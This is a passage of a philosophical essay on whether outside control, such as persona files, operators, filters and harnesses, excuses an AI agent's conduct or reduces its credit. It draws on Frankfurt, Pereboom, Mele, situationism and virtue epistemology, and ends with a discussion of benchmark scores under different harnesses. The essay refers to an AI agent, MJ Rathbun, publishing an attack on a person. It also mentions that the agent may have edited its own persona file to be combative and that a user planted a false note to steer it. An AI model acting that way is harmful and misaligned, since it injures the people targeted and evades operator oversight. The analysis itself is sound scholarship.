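| The agent's session logs | Whether the agent edited the file, and what it had just read | Edits that someone made outside a session |
| The operator's messages to the agent | Whether the operator ordered, saw or approved the attack | Whether the collection is complete |
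| The model companies' records | Text that the agent sent to each model, including the persona file when the harness loaded it | Anything the companies did not keep |

Several of these records would have to be read together. If the operator told the agent to toughen up and the agent then wrote "Don't stand down" in its own file, the file history would show that the agent made the edit, but the messages would be needed to show that it followed the operator's instruction. Lewis points out that an attacker can also steer an agent into editing its own file, in which case the session logs should show the text that prompted the edit.

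Even a complete set of records would not show that the combative lines caused the attack. To test that, someone would have to replay the rejection many times on the same model, with and without those lines, much as Fraile Navarro did with Paul's missing persona text. They would also need the logs to identify the model, because the operator kept switching models. The operator would normally hold everything in the table except the companies' records, which are scattered among several firms by the operator's choice.

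## Whether outside control removes a system's responsibility

Suppose the missing records in the MJ Rathbun case were found and showed that the operator had written every line of the persona file and could have deleted any post before it appeared. Someone could then argue that the attack wasn't the agent's fault, because the operator had made it what it was and controlled what it published. People make similar excuses for themselves when they say that they had no choice or that their upbringing made them like that. Philosophers have studied these excuses closely in people, so it makes sense to start there and ask later whether an AI agent can be responsible for anything at all. Responsibility here means moral responsibility, which makes someone a fitting target for credit or blame. It doesn't include the duty to take a post down.

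### Black and Jones

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) sets out the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have acted differently. "I had no choice" seems to work as an excuse because of this principle. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false.

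Frankfurt begins with threats. Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he does it. Whether the threat excuses him depends on the part it played. If Jones always carries out his decisions whatever the cost, the threat has no effect on him. If it frightens him so much that he forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible for the act. In a third version, Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts only on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt thinks this third Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

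One could object that the third Jones had a choice, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt introduced Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his intentions. Black watches, and will intervene only if he sees that Jones is about to decide on something else, using whatever is necessary, such as hypnosis, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

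Jones could not have done otherwise. But everything happened just as it would have if Black had stayed at home, and it seems unreasonable to excuse Jones, or to refuse him praise, because of a man who did nothing. Frankfurt concluded that lacking an alternative excuses someone only if he acted *only because* he lacked one. In his view, we normally accept "I had no choice" because we take the speaker to be explaining why he did it. (A footnote allows anyone who dislikes the human manipulator to replace Black with a machine.)

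### How Black knows what Jones will do

Black has to know in advance what Jones will decide, so Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before one kind of decision and never before the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet turned this detail into a dilemma, which the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* summarises. If the sign, or something behind it, causally determines the decision, the example assumes what it was meant to prove. Incompatibilists think that nobody is responsible for a decision that earlier causes determine, so they have no reason to agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign leaves the decision open, Jones could still have decided otherwise, and the example doesn't refute the principle that responsibility requires this ability.

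The philosopher Derk Pereboom replied with a different example. Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only after giving them a certain amount of attention. He can give them that much attention whenever he likes, but he might still cheat afterwards. Without his knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would make him choose to cheat if it detected that much attention. Joe never gives the moral reasons that much attention, and he cheats without the device activating.

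Joe would have to pay attention before he could decide to be honest, and the device responds to that attention, so it doesn't have to predict his decision. His inattention at any moment doesn't determine what he decides, because he could start paying attention a moment later. Joe's one alternative was to pay attention, in which case the device would have made him cheat and he would not have been to blame. But Pereboom argues that this alternative can't explain why Joe is to blame when he cheats without the device's intervention, since Joe had no idea that paying attention would clear him.

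A critic could still say that Joe's real fault was ignoring the moral reasons, and that he could have avoided doing so. That may be one of his faults, but he also seems blameworthy for cheating, so Pereboom's reply looks successful, even if it has not ended the dispute.

The dilemma matters less for the supports around an AI agent. An output filter needs no sign of what the agent will decide, because it waits for a finished draft. On Monday, the filter and the veto could have kept an attack off the site, but the agent could still have written one. Anyone who thinks responsibility requires an alternative can find one there, and anyone who agrees with Frankfurt doesn't need one. So on either view the agent is no less responsible for refusing, even though the same safeguards can lower its score in a causal calculation. (An incompatibilist may think that software is never responsible because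 earlier causes determine its output, but that objection has nothing to do with the filter.)

### Guidance control

If responsibility doesn't depend on alternatives, it has to depend on how the action actually came about. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes regulative control, which requires real alternatives, from guidance control, which requires only that a person guide his behaviour in the way that people who act freely do. Jones has only guidance control, and Fischer thinks that is enough for responsibility.

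Fischer and Mark Ravizza set two conditions for guidance control. The action has to come from a mechanism (a process such as ordinary deliberation) that is moderately responsive to reasons, and the mechanism has to be the agent's own. Suppose Black wants Jones to rob a shop. To check the first condition, we keep the process that led Jones to rob it and ask whether that process would have led him to stop if he had had a better reason to, such as seeing a police officer inside. We leave Black out because he played no part in the process. On the second condition, Ovenden (2018), a critic of the theory, explains in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* that people make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, which involves coming to see themselves as the agents of the behaviour it produces.

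A support that only monitors the agent affects neither condition, because it does not change the process that wrote the post. An operator who saw Tuesday's attack and let it through may also be to blame, but that does not excuse the agent.

A support that intervenes can break the connection between the agent's process and the result. If the operator rewrites a mild draft as an attack, the attack doesn't come from the agent's mechanism. Buckareff argues similarly in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that directly manipulating a person changes which causal process is taking place, so the result isn't an exercise of that person's intentional agency. If the operator instead sends the message "attack him", the agent still has to respond to it and may refuse, so the order is a much weaker excuse than the rewriting.

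The hardest supports to assess are those that shaped the mechanism, such as training or a persona file. The mechanism can still be responsive to reasons. For example, an agent with a combative persona might drop an attack when it learns that its target is a child. It is less clear whether the agent owns its behaviour. The operator could add a line to the persona file telling the agent to take full responsibility for whatever it posts, and the agent would probably then describe itself that way. It would be odd if typing a sentence could make the agent own its behaviour. But the theory has the same difficulty with persons, because someone might implant in a person both a motive and the sense that the motive is his own.

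### Professor Plum

Pereboom's four-case argument relies on manipulation of this kind. It targets compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. In each case, Professor Plum decides to kill White for personal advantage, and does.

Plum also meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed. The decision is in character, and the desire behind it isn't irresistible. Plum wants to have the desire that moves him, as Frankfurt requires. He would have decided differently if he had expected much worse consequences for himself, as Fischer and Ravizza require. He can also understand moral reasons, and usually acts on them when his selfish reasons are weak. The process in his brain is the same in every case, but the cases differ in what causally determines the decision.

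| Case | What determines Plum's decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason, which makes his reasoning strongly selfish. Otherwise he would not have killed White |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would make this decision in these circumstances |
| 3 | His community's training gave him the same habits of reasoning before he was able to prevent or change it |
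| 4 | He had a normal upbringing, in a universe where past states and the laws of nature determine everything |

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. The main difference in Case 2 is that the neuroscientists acted decades earlier, and the delay doesn't seem to matter. In Case 3 a community does what the neuroscientists did. In Case 4 no other person brings about the decision, but Pereboom thinks this is irrelevant too, because Plum would be no more responsible in Case 1 if a machine that had formed by chance manipulated him. If none of these differences matters, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision.

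Pereboom uses "responsibility" to mean basic desert, which is deserving blame simply for having done something while understanding that it was wrong, whatever good or harm the blaming does. If his argument succeeds, it applies far beyond manipulated people. In a deterministic world, an operator who wrote a vicious persona file would deserve no more blame than the agent that followed it. Systems that depend on outside supports would therefore have no special excuse.

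### Accepting that Plum may be responsible

Michael McKenna's *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008) reverses the argument, starting from Case 4, in which Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Whether such a person is responsible is the question in dispute, so an open-minded reader should start from the view that it isn't clear that Plum is not responsible. If the cases don't differ in any way that matters, the same is true of Case 1, in which Plum is manipulated. This conclusion is more cautious than the claim that the manipulated Plum is to blame.

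Pereboom accepts that we should start with an open mind about Case 4, but says this means being open to new considerations, and Case 1 may be one. This seems right, but it makes the argument depend on how far we can trust our reaction to Case 1. McKenna doubts that we can trust it far, because our intuitions developed alongside ordinary practices and may become unreliable in such strange circumstances. He also points to real people, such as some new parents and religious converts, who change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change.

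Some experimental evidence supports this doubt. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* reports that people's judgements about free will and responsibility varied with whether a story involved one manipulated agent or a universe of them. But whether other people are manipulated doesn't affect how far an agent's own decision is determined, so we may be reacting partly to Plum's being singled out. We also rightly blame the neuroscientists, and may then wrongly infer that Plum can't be to blame as well. One party's blame doesn't automatically reduce another's, though the same inference is tempting with AI agents.

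### History or present structure

The other main reply is that Plum is responsible in some of the cases but not in others. Pereboom notes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that anyone who says this has to find a plausible condition on responsibility that Plum fails to meet in some cases. Many philosophers think this condition concerns how a person came to have his motives.

Two examples from the philosopher Alfred Mele, both quoted in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024), show the appeal of this idea. In the first, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals but had misgivings, so he freely set about getting rid of the misgivings, and succeeded. Now he stalks and kills a man. In the second, Sally was one of the kindest people on earth when she went to bed last night. While she slept,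 a team of psychologists erased her values and implanted Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, which surprises her. She reflects, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon.

Chuck and Sally have much the same values when they kill, and may be equally able to respond to reasons, but many people blame only Chuck. One explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities to control her own mental life, whereas Chuck used his. De Marco and Cyr's *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* calls theories that rely on this difference "bypassing views" and counts Fischer and Ravizza's theory among them. On that theory, Sally does not own the process that now produces her decisions if she never took responsibility for it.

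Many people would still excuse Sally if a freak electromagnetic storm, rather than a person using her, had changed her in the same way. This suggests that the bypassing matters more than who or what caused it.

Frankfurt disagrees with all of this. He holds that how free a choice is does "not depend on the origin of the conditions" that lead to it. It depends on the person's structure at the time, particularly whether she endorses the desire that moves her. Since Sally endorses hers, she is as responsible as Chuck. One argument for this view is that nobody chooses the genes and early upbringing that first form their character, so an unchosen origin can't by itself be an excuse. But it is hard to accept that someone could make the kindest person on earth fully to blame for murder by operating on her for a few hours.

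McKenna has suggested that Sally is as responsible for killing her neighbour as Chuck is for the killing he commits, but that Chuck, unlike Sally, is also responsible for having become a killer. This explains part of the difference in our reactions, though probably not the feeling that Sally is as much a victim as her neighbour.

Another of Mele's examples shows that theories that require the right history also face a difficulty. A goddess, Diana, creates a fertilised egg in a deterministic universe, knowing that it will grow into a man named Ernie who will perform a certain act thirty years later. She bypasses none of his capacities, because he has none when she acts. So if Ernie isn't responsible, bypassing can't be the reason. De Marco and Cyr note that philosophers who excuse Sally often accept that agents like Ernie are responsible.

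The dispute over history would remain even if determinism were false. In a variation on Sally's story, the psychologists change a kind woman's values, but it is undetermined until the last moment whether she will decide to kill one neighbour, decide to kill another, or pass out. Many people would still excuse her if she decided to kill.

An AI agent's situation can resemble each of these cases. Training is a bit like Diana's work, since it happens before there is any agent to bypass. An operator who rewrites the persona file overnight is more like the psychologists. If MJ Rathbun itself added "Don't stand down" to its file, it was more like Chuck, although Chuck acted freely and knew what he was trying to become.

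The comparison with Sally is imperfect, because the psychologists changed her values directly, whereas a persona file is text that the model reads. If the model sometimes refuses to follow a vicious line in the file, the operator is partly working through the model's capacities, as a bad adviser works through a person's. If the model adopts whatever the file contains, the operator is closer to bypassing those capacities. An experimenter could measure how often the model refuses, but the result would matter only to those who think an agent's history affects its responsibility. On Frankfurt's view, it makes no difference who wrote the file or how readily the model accepted it. His disagreement with Mele is therefore about outside control that forms an agent, and it does not support the idea that monitoring alone excuses one.

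### A journalist on life support

Many theorists of biological agency think that an agent has to help maintain itself. If they are right, ownership of a mechanism might also require some self-maintenance. Suppose a journalist's lungs and kidneys have failed, so a ventilator breathes for her, a dialysis machine cleans her blood and nurses look after both machines. She knowingly types a false accusation against a rival. The machines keep her alive, but they didn't make her dislike him or lie about him. She is as much to blame as a healthy journalist would be, because the lie came from her ordinary reasoning and she would have dropped it if she had expected to be caught.

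Sally's body, by contrast, maintains itself on the morning after the psychologists' visit, and many people still excuse her. Those who don't excuse her have other reasons, such as Frankfurt's, and neither judgment depends on how much of her bodily upkeep she does herself.

Dependence gives other people leverage. If a nurse threatened to switch off the ventilator unless the journalist wrote the accusation, and she wrote it for that reason, she would have an excellent excuse. If she had already decided to write it and the threat played no part, she would be responsible for it, like Frankfurt's third Jones.

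Some devices affect a person's reasoning instead of keeping her alive. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) imagine Mari, whose severe borderline personality disorder leaves her unable to choose freely in some situations. A smart shirt helps her control her impulses, so she becomes responsible for choices she could not freely make before. They also imagine Reko, who lets an AI assistant plan his days until his decisions come from the assistant rather than from him, which reduces his responsibility.

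Telakivi and colleagues suggest counting Mari's shirt as part of the agent and Reko's assistant as something outside that suppresses him. This looks like moving the boundary to suit the outcome, but their reason is that the capacities needed for responsibility belong to the agent, and the shirt helps supply them. Still, we can reach their verdicts without moving the boundary, because the shirt improves Mari's control over her choices, while the assistant replaces Reko's control over his.

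The best case for making self-maintenance a condition on ownership concerns values rather than bodies. Suppose a patient loses her values every night, and a hospital computer restores them each morning. If the computer restores exactly what she had, she seems as responsible for her conduct as anyone else who sleeps. If a technician alters the stored copy, she wakes up in Sally's position. She depends on the computer equally in both cases, but somebody has changed her values only in the second. Similarly, when a harness reloads an agent's persona file each session, the reloading matters less than who changed the file in between. A system that maintains its own values gives outsiders fewer chances to change them. Self-maintenance is therefore useful evidence about the history of a system's values, but it doesn't seem to be a further condition on owning them.

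### Whether an AI system can be responsible at all

Outside control can excuse a system only if the system is capable of being responsible. A roof tile blown down by the wind, for example, needs no excuse because it can't be responsible for anything. Telakivi and colleagues use fairly standard conditions for moral agency, which require an agent to be able to choose freely, to deliberate about what it ought to do in the light of moral reasons, and to act on the result, with the motivation to do so.

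In *Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems*, Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero (2026) deny that AI systems have moral properties of their own. When a program seems to have them, they argue, we are seeing the morality of the people who designed and use it. One of their reasons is that all AI systems have the same goal, which is to give the most probable response while minimising some error. That fairly describes how developers train many models, but it doesn't show what a trained model can do, just as an account of natural selection doesn't show whether people can be moral.

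Di Stasio and colleagues' argument from consciousness is harder to answer. Responsibility traditionally requires control over an action and awareness of certain facts about it. They think both seem to involve conscious states, which they decline to attribute to AI systems. (They also associate control with the ability to do otherwise and call that principle Frankfurt's, although he stated it in order to reject it.) They cite a survey in which 17% of AI researchers and 18% of American adults believed that at least one AI system has subjective experience, and they blame science fiction for such beliefs. The survey doesn't settle which side is right. But if responsibility requires consciousness, anyone who holds an AI agent responsible needs evidence that it is conscious. Fluent conversation is weak evidence, because the models learned from text that conscious people wrote.

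They add that AI can be safe without artificial moral agents and that there are strong moral reasons not to create such agents. This argument is about what to build, so it would not show that an existing system lacked responsibility if it met the conditions.

The case in favour starts with doubt about whether consciousness is necessary. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose broad definition of agency also fits an octopus's arm, defended a "mindless morality" that does not require it. Guidance control also supports this case, since neither of its conditions explicitly mentions consciousness. An experimenter could tell the agent on the discussion site that the stranger is a child, is a politician or has agreed to the mockery, and see whether its posts change in sensible ways. If they do, the agent responds to moral reasons, at least in its behaviour.

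That would be evidence for the first condition, but the second is more demanding. It requires an agent to see itself as the source of what it does, and Fraile Navarro's experiment showed that a missing block of text can change whom an agent means by "I". Brain injuries can also disturb a person's sense of who is acting, but that person already had such a sense, and nobody has shown that the agent has one even when all its files are in place.

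People also usually expect the person they blame to react. MJ Rathbun published an apology, but whether an apology affects an agent's later conduct may depend on whether the harness saves it and loads it again. Outside supports can therefore help determine how well an agent responds to blame. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the agent can't be responsible, since people with severe amnesia also need others to remind them of what they did. On present evidence, the case for holding AI agents morally responsible is considerably weaker than the case that they respond to reasons.

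Di Stasio and colleagues propose tracing what each person and component contributed to an outcome, without having to treat the software as a moral agent. They offer this partly as an answer to "responsibility gaps", in which nobody seems to be responsible for what a machine did. Frankfurt's argument is useful even if no AI agent can be responsible, because it also applies to the people involved. The operator's veto doesn't excuse the user who planted the false note about a mock feud, and the platform's power to suspend the account doesn't excuse an operator who wrote a vicious persona file.

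## Credit for conduct and skill that depend on outside support

People also use outside support as a reason to withhold praise. Someone who gives up drinking in a town without a bar gets less admiration than someone who does it while working as a bartender. If good behaviour mostly comes from good surroundings, perhaps few people deserve much credit for their characters. Philosophers began to worry about this after reading psychology experiments, including one on theology students.

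### The Good Samaritan in a hurry

In December 1970, Darley and Batson (1973, *From Jerusalem to Jericho*) sent students from Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to record a short talk in another building. On the way, each student walked through an alley where a man working for the researchers sat slumped in a doorway with his head down. He coughed twice and groaned as the student passed. Some students were going to talk about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past a man beaten by robbers and a Samaritan stops to help. An assistant had told some students that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare.

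The analysis covered 40 students. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered some help, against 45% of those going straight over and 10% of those who were late. Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would help, though they were related to the kind of help. Students who did not see religion as a search for meaning were more likely to be among the helpers who refused to leave, even after the man had told them that he had taken his pills and only needed to rest. (He grew increasingly panicky, because the next student was due.)

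The percentages come from small groups (five students out of eight, ten out of 22 and one out of ten), and the middle group is so large because of a mistake in assigning students. The evidence is weaker for the study's other famous finding, which people often retell as showing that thinking about the Good Samaritan makes no difference to whether someone helps. Of the students with that topic, 53% helped, against 29% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups of 19 and 21 the data fit anything from a slight drop to a rise of more than 50 percentage points. The published averages imply that only four students were both late and due to speak on the parable, the combination people remember.

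The study also didn't measure kindness, so it can't show that kind students were no more likely to stop. Darley and Batson warn against thinking of the late students as callous. Some hurried past without realising that the man might need help. Others seemed anxious afterwards, and had apparently been torn between helping him and helping the experimenter who was waiting for them.

Findings like these support situationism, which Upton defines as the thesis that differences in people's behaviour typically depend on the situations they are in, or think they are in, rather than on their traits of character. John Doris, in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), used such research against moral theories in the tradition of Aristotle. If people had a robust trait of compassion, they would show it in many kinds of situation, and something as minor as being late would not stop them. Since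 minor things repeatedly do stop people in experiments, Doris inferred that such traits are probably rare. People may instead have narrow traits, such as being helpful when they have time. Much of their good conduct would then depend on situations that happen to bring it out.

The psychological evidence is less one-sided than this suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, many psychologists had left the situationist movement by the 1980s, and very few would accept its original claims today. In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), Rachana Kamtekar objects that the experiments test for separate dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, whereas traditional virtue ethics is also concerned with how people reason. A late student who decided that the waiting experimenter had the stronger claim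 may have been acting on his character, even if he judged badly. This reply is weaker for the students who never saw the man as someone in need, because noticing need seems to be part of compassion.

### Virtue that depends on company

Merritt (2000), in *Virtue Ethics and Situationist Personality Psychology*, answers the challenge by giving up the demand that character be independent of outside support. Aristotle held that a virtuous person acts from a firm and unchanging state. Merritt thinks the Aristotelian tradition has taken this to mean that virtue, once someone has it, shouldn't depend much on particular relationships or settings. She prefers David Hume's approach, which counts a quality of mind as a virtue if it is useful or agreeable to the person who has it or to others. It matters that the quality lasts, but it can last because friends, colleagues and institutions help sustain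 it.

A nurse who has been patient with difficult patients for thirty years, on a well-staffed ward where her colleagues are patient too, might well become short-tempered on a worse ward. On Merritt's view, her patience is still a virtue, and it seems right to give her credit for it. If she is patient for the patients' sake, the good staffing doesn't change that. But if she is rude whenever her colleagues leave the room, a wish to fit in probably explains her patience better than concern for the patients does.

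An Aristotelian can reply that people need virtue most when they are in bad company, and someone whose honesty depends on honest colleagues won't stay honest in a corrupt office. This is a good reason to value self-sufficient honesty more highly and to choose colleagues carefully, but the honesty people display among honest colleagues may still be their own.

### Arranging one's own supports

Doris also drew practical advice from situationism. He imagined someone whose spouse is away and whose colleague, after a long flirtation with him, invites him to dinner. The person might accept because he trusts his character. Doris thinks he would be wiser to decline, because refusing the dinner is easier than resisting temptation at the end of it.

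Heath and Anderson (2009), in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, think that much of what looks like willpower depends on outside support. Self-disciplined people often arrange their lives so that they seldom have to resist anything. Heath and Anderson call this distributed willpower. A woman who means to run every morning can put her running shoes in front of the coffee maker, and lay out her clothes the night before to make starting easier. She can also remove bookmarks from her browser so that she is less likely to waste time. People also rely on one another, for example by accepting deadlines or letting a spouse nag them.

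Heath and Anderson note that college students, especially in their first two years, have far more trouble with procrastination than the general public. This is weak evidence of how the students will work elsewhere, because they have often just lost the parents, routines and familiar desks that used to keep them working. Their youth may also contribute. Heath and Anderson conclude that self-discipline is a feature of people in particular contexts, with the right supports, and not simply a personality trait.

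An obvious objection is that changing one's surroundings also takes willpower. In an article for Knowledge at Wharton, a writer who tells students that willpower is overrated reports that one of them inevitably says this. But the model of procrastination that Heath and Anderson use suggests that people need less willpower to make arrangements well in advance than to resist temptation when it comes. In this model, people discount the future most steeply in the short run. A simple version divides each cost by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose that washing the dishes takes 10 units of effort today and 15 tomorrow, after the food has hardened. This evening the two costs feel like 10 and 7.5, so waiting seems better. Ten days earlier, they feel like about 0.9 and 1.25, so washing up promptly seems better.

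It is less clear whether we deserve more credit for what we do when we arrange the supports ourselves. Ruth puts her running shoes in front of the coffee maker, while Sam's wife puts his there. Ruth and Sam both then run because they want to be healthy, and they deserve about the same credit for running. Ruth also deserves some credit for her foresight, as Sam's wife does for hers.

Ulysses, a standard example of self-control, relied much more on outside support. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later orders, and when he heard the Sirens he begged to be released. He deserves credit for the plan, but not much for staying on the ship, because the ropes kept him there. Credit for an act therefore depends mostly on how much the support leaves the person to do, which is a separate question from who arranged it.

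People do not arrange most of their supports themselves. Heath and Anderson point out that going to bed on time used to take little self-control because television stations stopped broadcasting around midnight, pubs closed and buses stopped running. If people earned credit only when they had made their own supports, those who inherited good ones would get none for anything they did with them. Heath and Anderson also note that access to supports is unequal, and give homeless people as an example. A man who misses appointments may be trying harder than one who keeps them with a secretary's help.

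### Knowing with other people's help

Someone who guesses an answer correctly doesn't know it. Ernest Sosa and John Greco explain the difference in terms of credit. Kelp (2011) describes the central idea as cognitive success due to an exercise of cognitive ability, so a person knows something when her belief is true because of, say, her good eyesight or memory. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A gust may blow a skilful shot off course and a second gust may blow it back on. The archer shot well and the arrow hits the target, but her skill isn't the reason it hits.

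Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to the credit theory concerns a visitor who gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees the way to the Sears Tower. The stranger gives him accurate directions, and the visitor now knows the way. But his belief is true mainly because the stranger knows the city. Lackey thinks this creates a dilemma for the theory. If the visitor's small contribution doesn't earn him credit, the theory wrongly implies that he doesn't know the way. If it does, the theory also implies that people whose beliefs are true by luck deserve credit, since they usually exercise some ability too.

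Greco replied that people can share credit. A footballer who taps in a brilliant pass deserves credit for the goal, even if the passer deserves more. He wouldn't deserve any if the ball had bounced off his head while he was looking the other way. The visitor did a little more than a player in that position, since he chose a plausible person to ask and would presumably have rejected absurd directions. This seems a good answer about credit, though it leaves open how large a share knowledge requires.

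A support can also guarantee success while leaving the person no credit. In one of Duncan Pritchard's examples, a man reads the temperature from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. A hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. The man's beliefs are always true, but his ability to read a thermometer doesn't explain why.

Devices are harder to classify because a person can come to use one as she uses her own memory, as Otto did with his notebook. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology*, Pritchard thinks the test is whether the device is integrated into the person's cognitive character, roughly the settled abilities with which she forms her beliefs. A map application might qualify if she has used it for years and can tell when it is wrong, but a chip that a surgeon secretly put in her head would not, however accurate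 the beliefs it gave her.

A person's success can seem to be mainly to the credit of a device's designers, even when people know about the device. Krist Vaesen imagines an airport baggage screener whose machine sometimes displays a fake bomb to keep her alert. On a bad day she spots a real bomb only because the machine has kept her alert, and Vaesen gives the credit mainly to the machine's designers. Kelp replies that such cases pose no new problem for credit theories. His reply seems right here, since the screener still recognised the bomb herself.

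The title of Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* refers to a rich Roman with a terrible memory whom Seneca mocked in a letter. Sabinus bought slaves who had memorised Homer and other poets, had them feed him lines at dinner, and thought he knew whatever anyone in his house knew. A guest urged him to take up wrestling. When Sabinus protested that he could barely stay alive, the guest pointed out how many healthy slaves he had. The joke works because nobody can wrestle by proxy, though it is less obvious whether someone can know by proxy. But the slaves knew the poems themselves, so they have a better claim to the credit than a notebook would.

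In schools, this becomes a question about what to test. Someone who will always have a calculator at work may be better off learning to use it well. Pritchard, in *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education*, considers the natural view that education should instead improve students' unaided abilities, and that technology can at best help them learn.

### One model with two harnesses

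A similar dispute arose over an AI model in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and is scored on efficiency compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both the best scores so far.

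The Standard harness is deliberately simple and works the same way for every company's models. It supplies everything needed to solve a game, but the model has to decide what to write down and carry forward in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also carries the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compresses long conversations.

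| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. Changing only the harness adds about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so the harness's contribution depends on the effort level.

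OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the simple harness was underrating its models. The company explained that the harness discarded the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh at each move from only its past moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says it trains its models this way and runs them the same way in ChatGPT.

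OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its argument is reasonable. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and would have done worse if they had forgotten it every time. ARC Prize's use of the Standard harness is also reasonable, because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both kinds of score, and doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

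The technology news site TNW took a harder line in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, pointing out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. That is good evidence that the harness matters, but the headline overstates the case. The harness doesn't choose the moves, and Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same harness features, though Sol was tested on the public games and Astra on the semi-private ones.

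TNW is right about the most widely spread comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which changed both the model and the harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large improvement. A quotation on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a similar omission. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says there that Astra effectively reached human parity, citing that it beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize's own page makes clear that this result came from the Provider Adapter.

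The retained reasoning plausibly counts among Astra's abilities by Pritchard's standard of integration. The harness stores it, but the model produced it during the same game and had learned in training to work with it. This is harder to judge with a third harness, PRO-LONG, because it also lets the model run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is fair in a comparison with people who had no such tools. But Astra deserves credit for writing the programs, much as Ruth does for putting out her shoes.

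### Three standards for credit

These disputes are easier to settle once we separate three standards that people use for credit.

| Standard | Question it answers | Seminary student | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the support | Would the success survive losing this support? | Does he stop even when he is late? | 62.7%, without OpenAI's own memory features |
| Success with the usual support | What can people expect in ordinary use? | Does he stop on a normal day? | Up to 99.9%, with those features |
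| Difference with the support held fixed | What does this one add that another would not? | Does he stop more often than others who are equally late? | 62.7%, against 7.8% for Sol in the same harness |

Nothing succeeds without any support, so anyone testing for unaided success has to specify which support they are removing. Even the late students had the map the assistant had drawn for them, and the Standard harness still stores notes. Such a test is useful when someone may lose the support, as the nurse would if she moved to a worse ward. As a general measure of credit it is too harsh, because a pianist deserves credit for a concert even though she couldn't have given it without a piano.

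Success with the usual support is generally what employers and customers care about. But this standard can give too much credit, since the man with the broken thermometer succeeds every time. It also depends on what counts as usual, and a company selling a model has a reason to choose the most flattering conditions.

Holding the support fixed shows what a system contributes only if we compare it with another system given the same support. Anyone who can read a number would form equally accurate beliefs from the broken thermometer, so the man's success doesn't depend on any special skill. A program that pressed buttons at random in the Provider Adapter would presumably score close to zero, so Astra's success there depends on Astra.

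Whether Astra is better than another good model is a separate question from whether Astra solved the games. If every new model scored 100% with the adapter, none would have an advantage over the others, but each would still have solved the games. Similarly, the one late student who stopped stands out more than the five who stopped when they had time, but those five helped the man too. The agent on the discussion site refused to attack a stranger on Monday. If every other model would have refused with the same persona file, the refusal wouldn't be a reason to choose that agent's model over the others, but it may still have been the agent's own.

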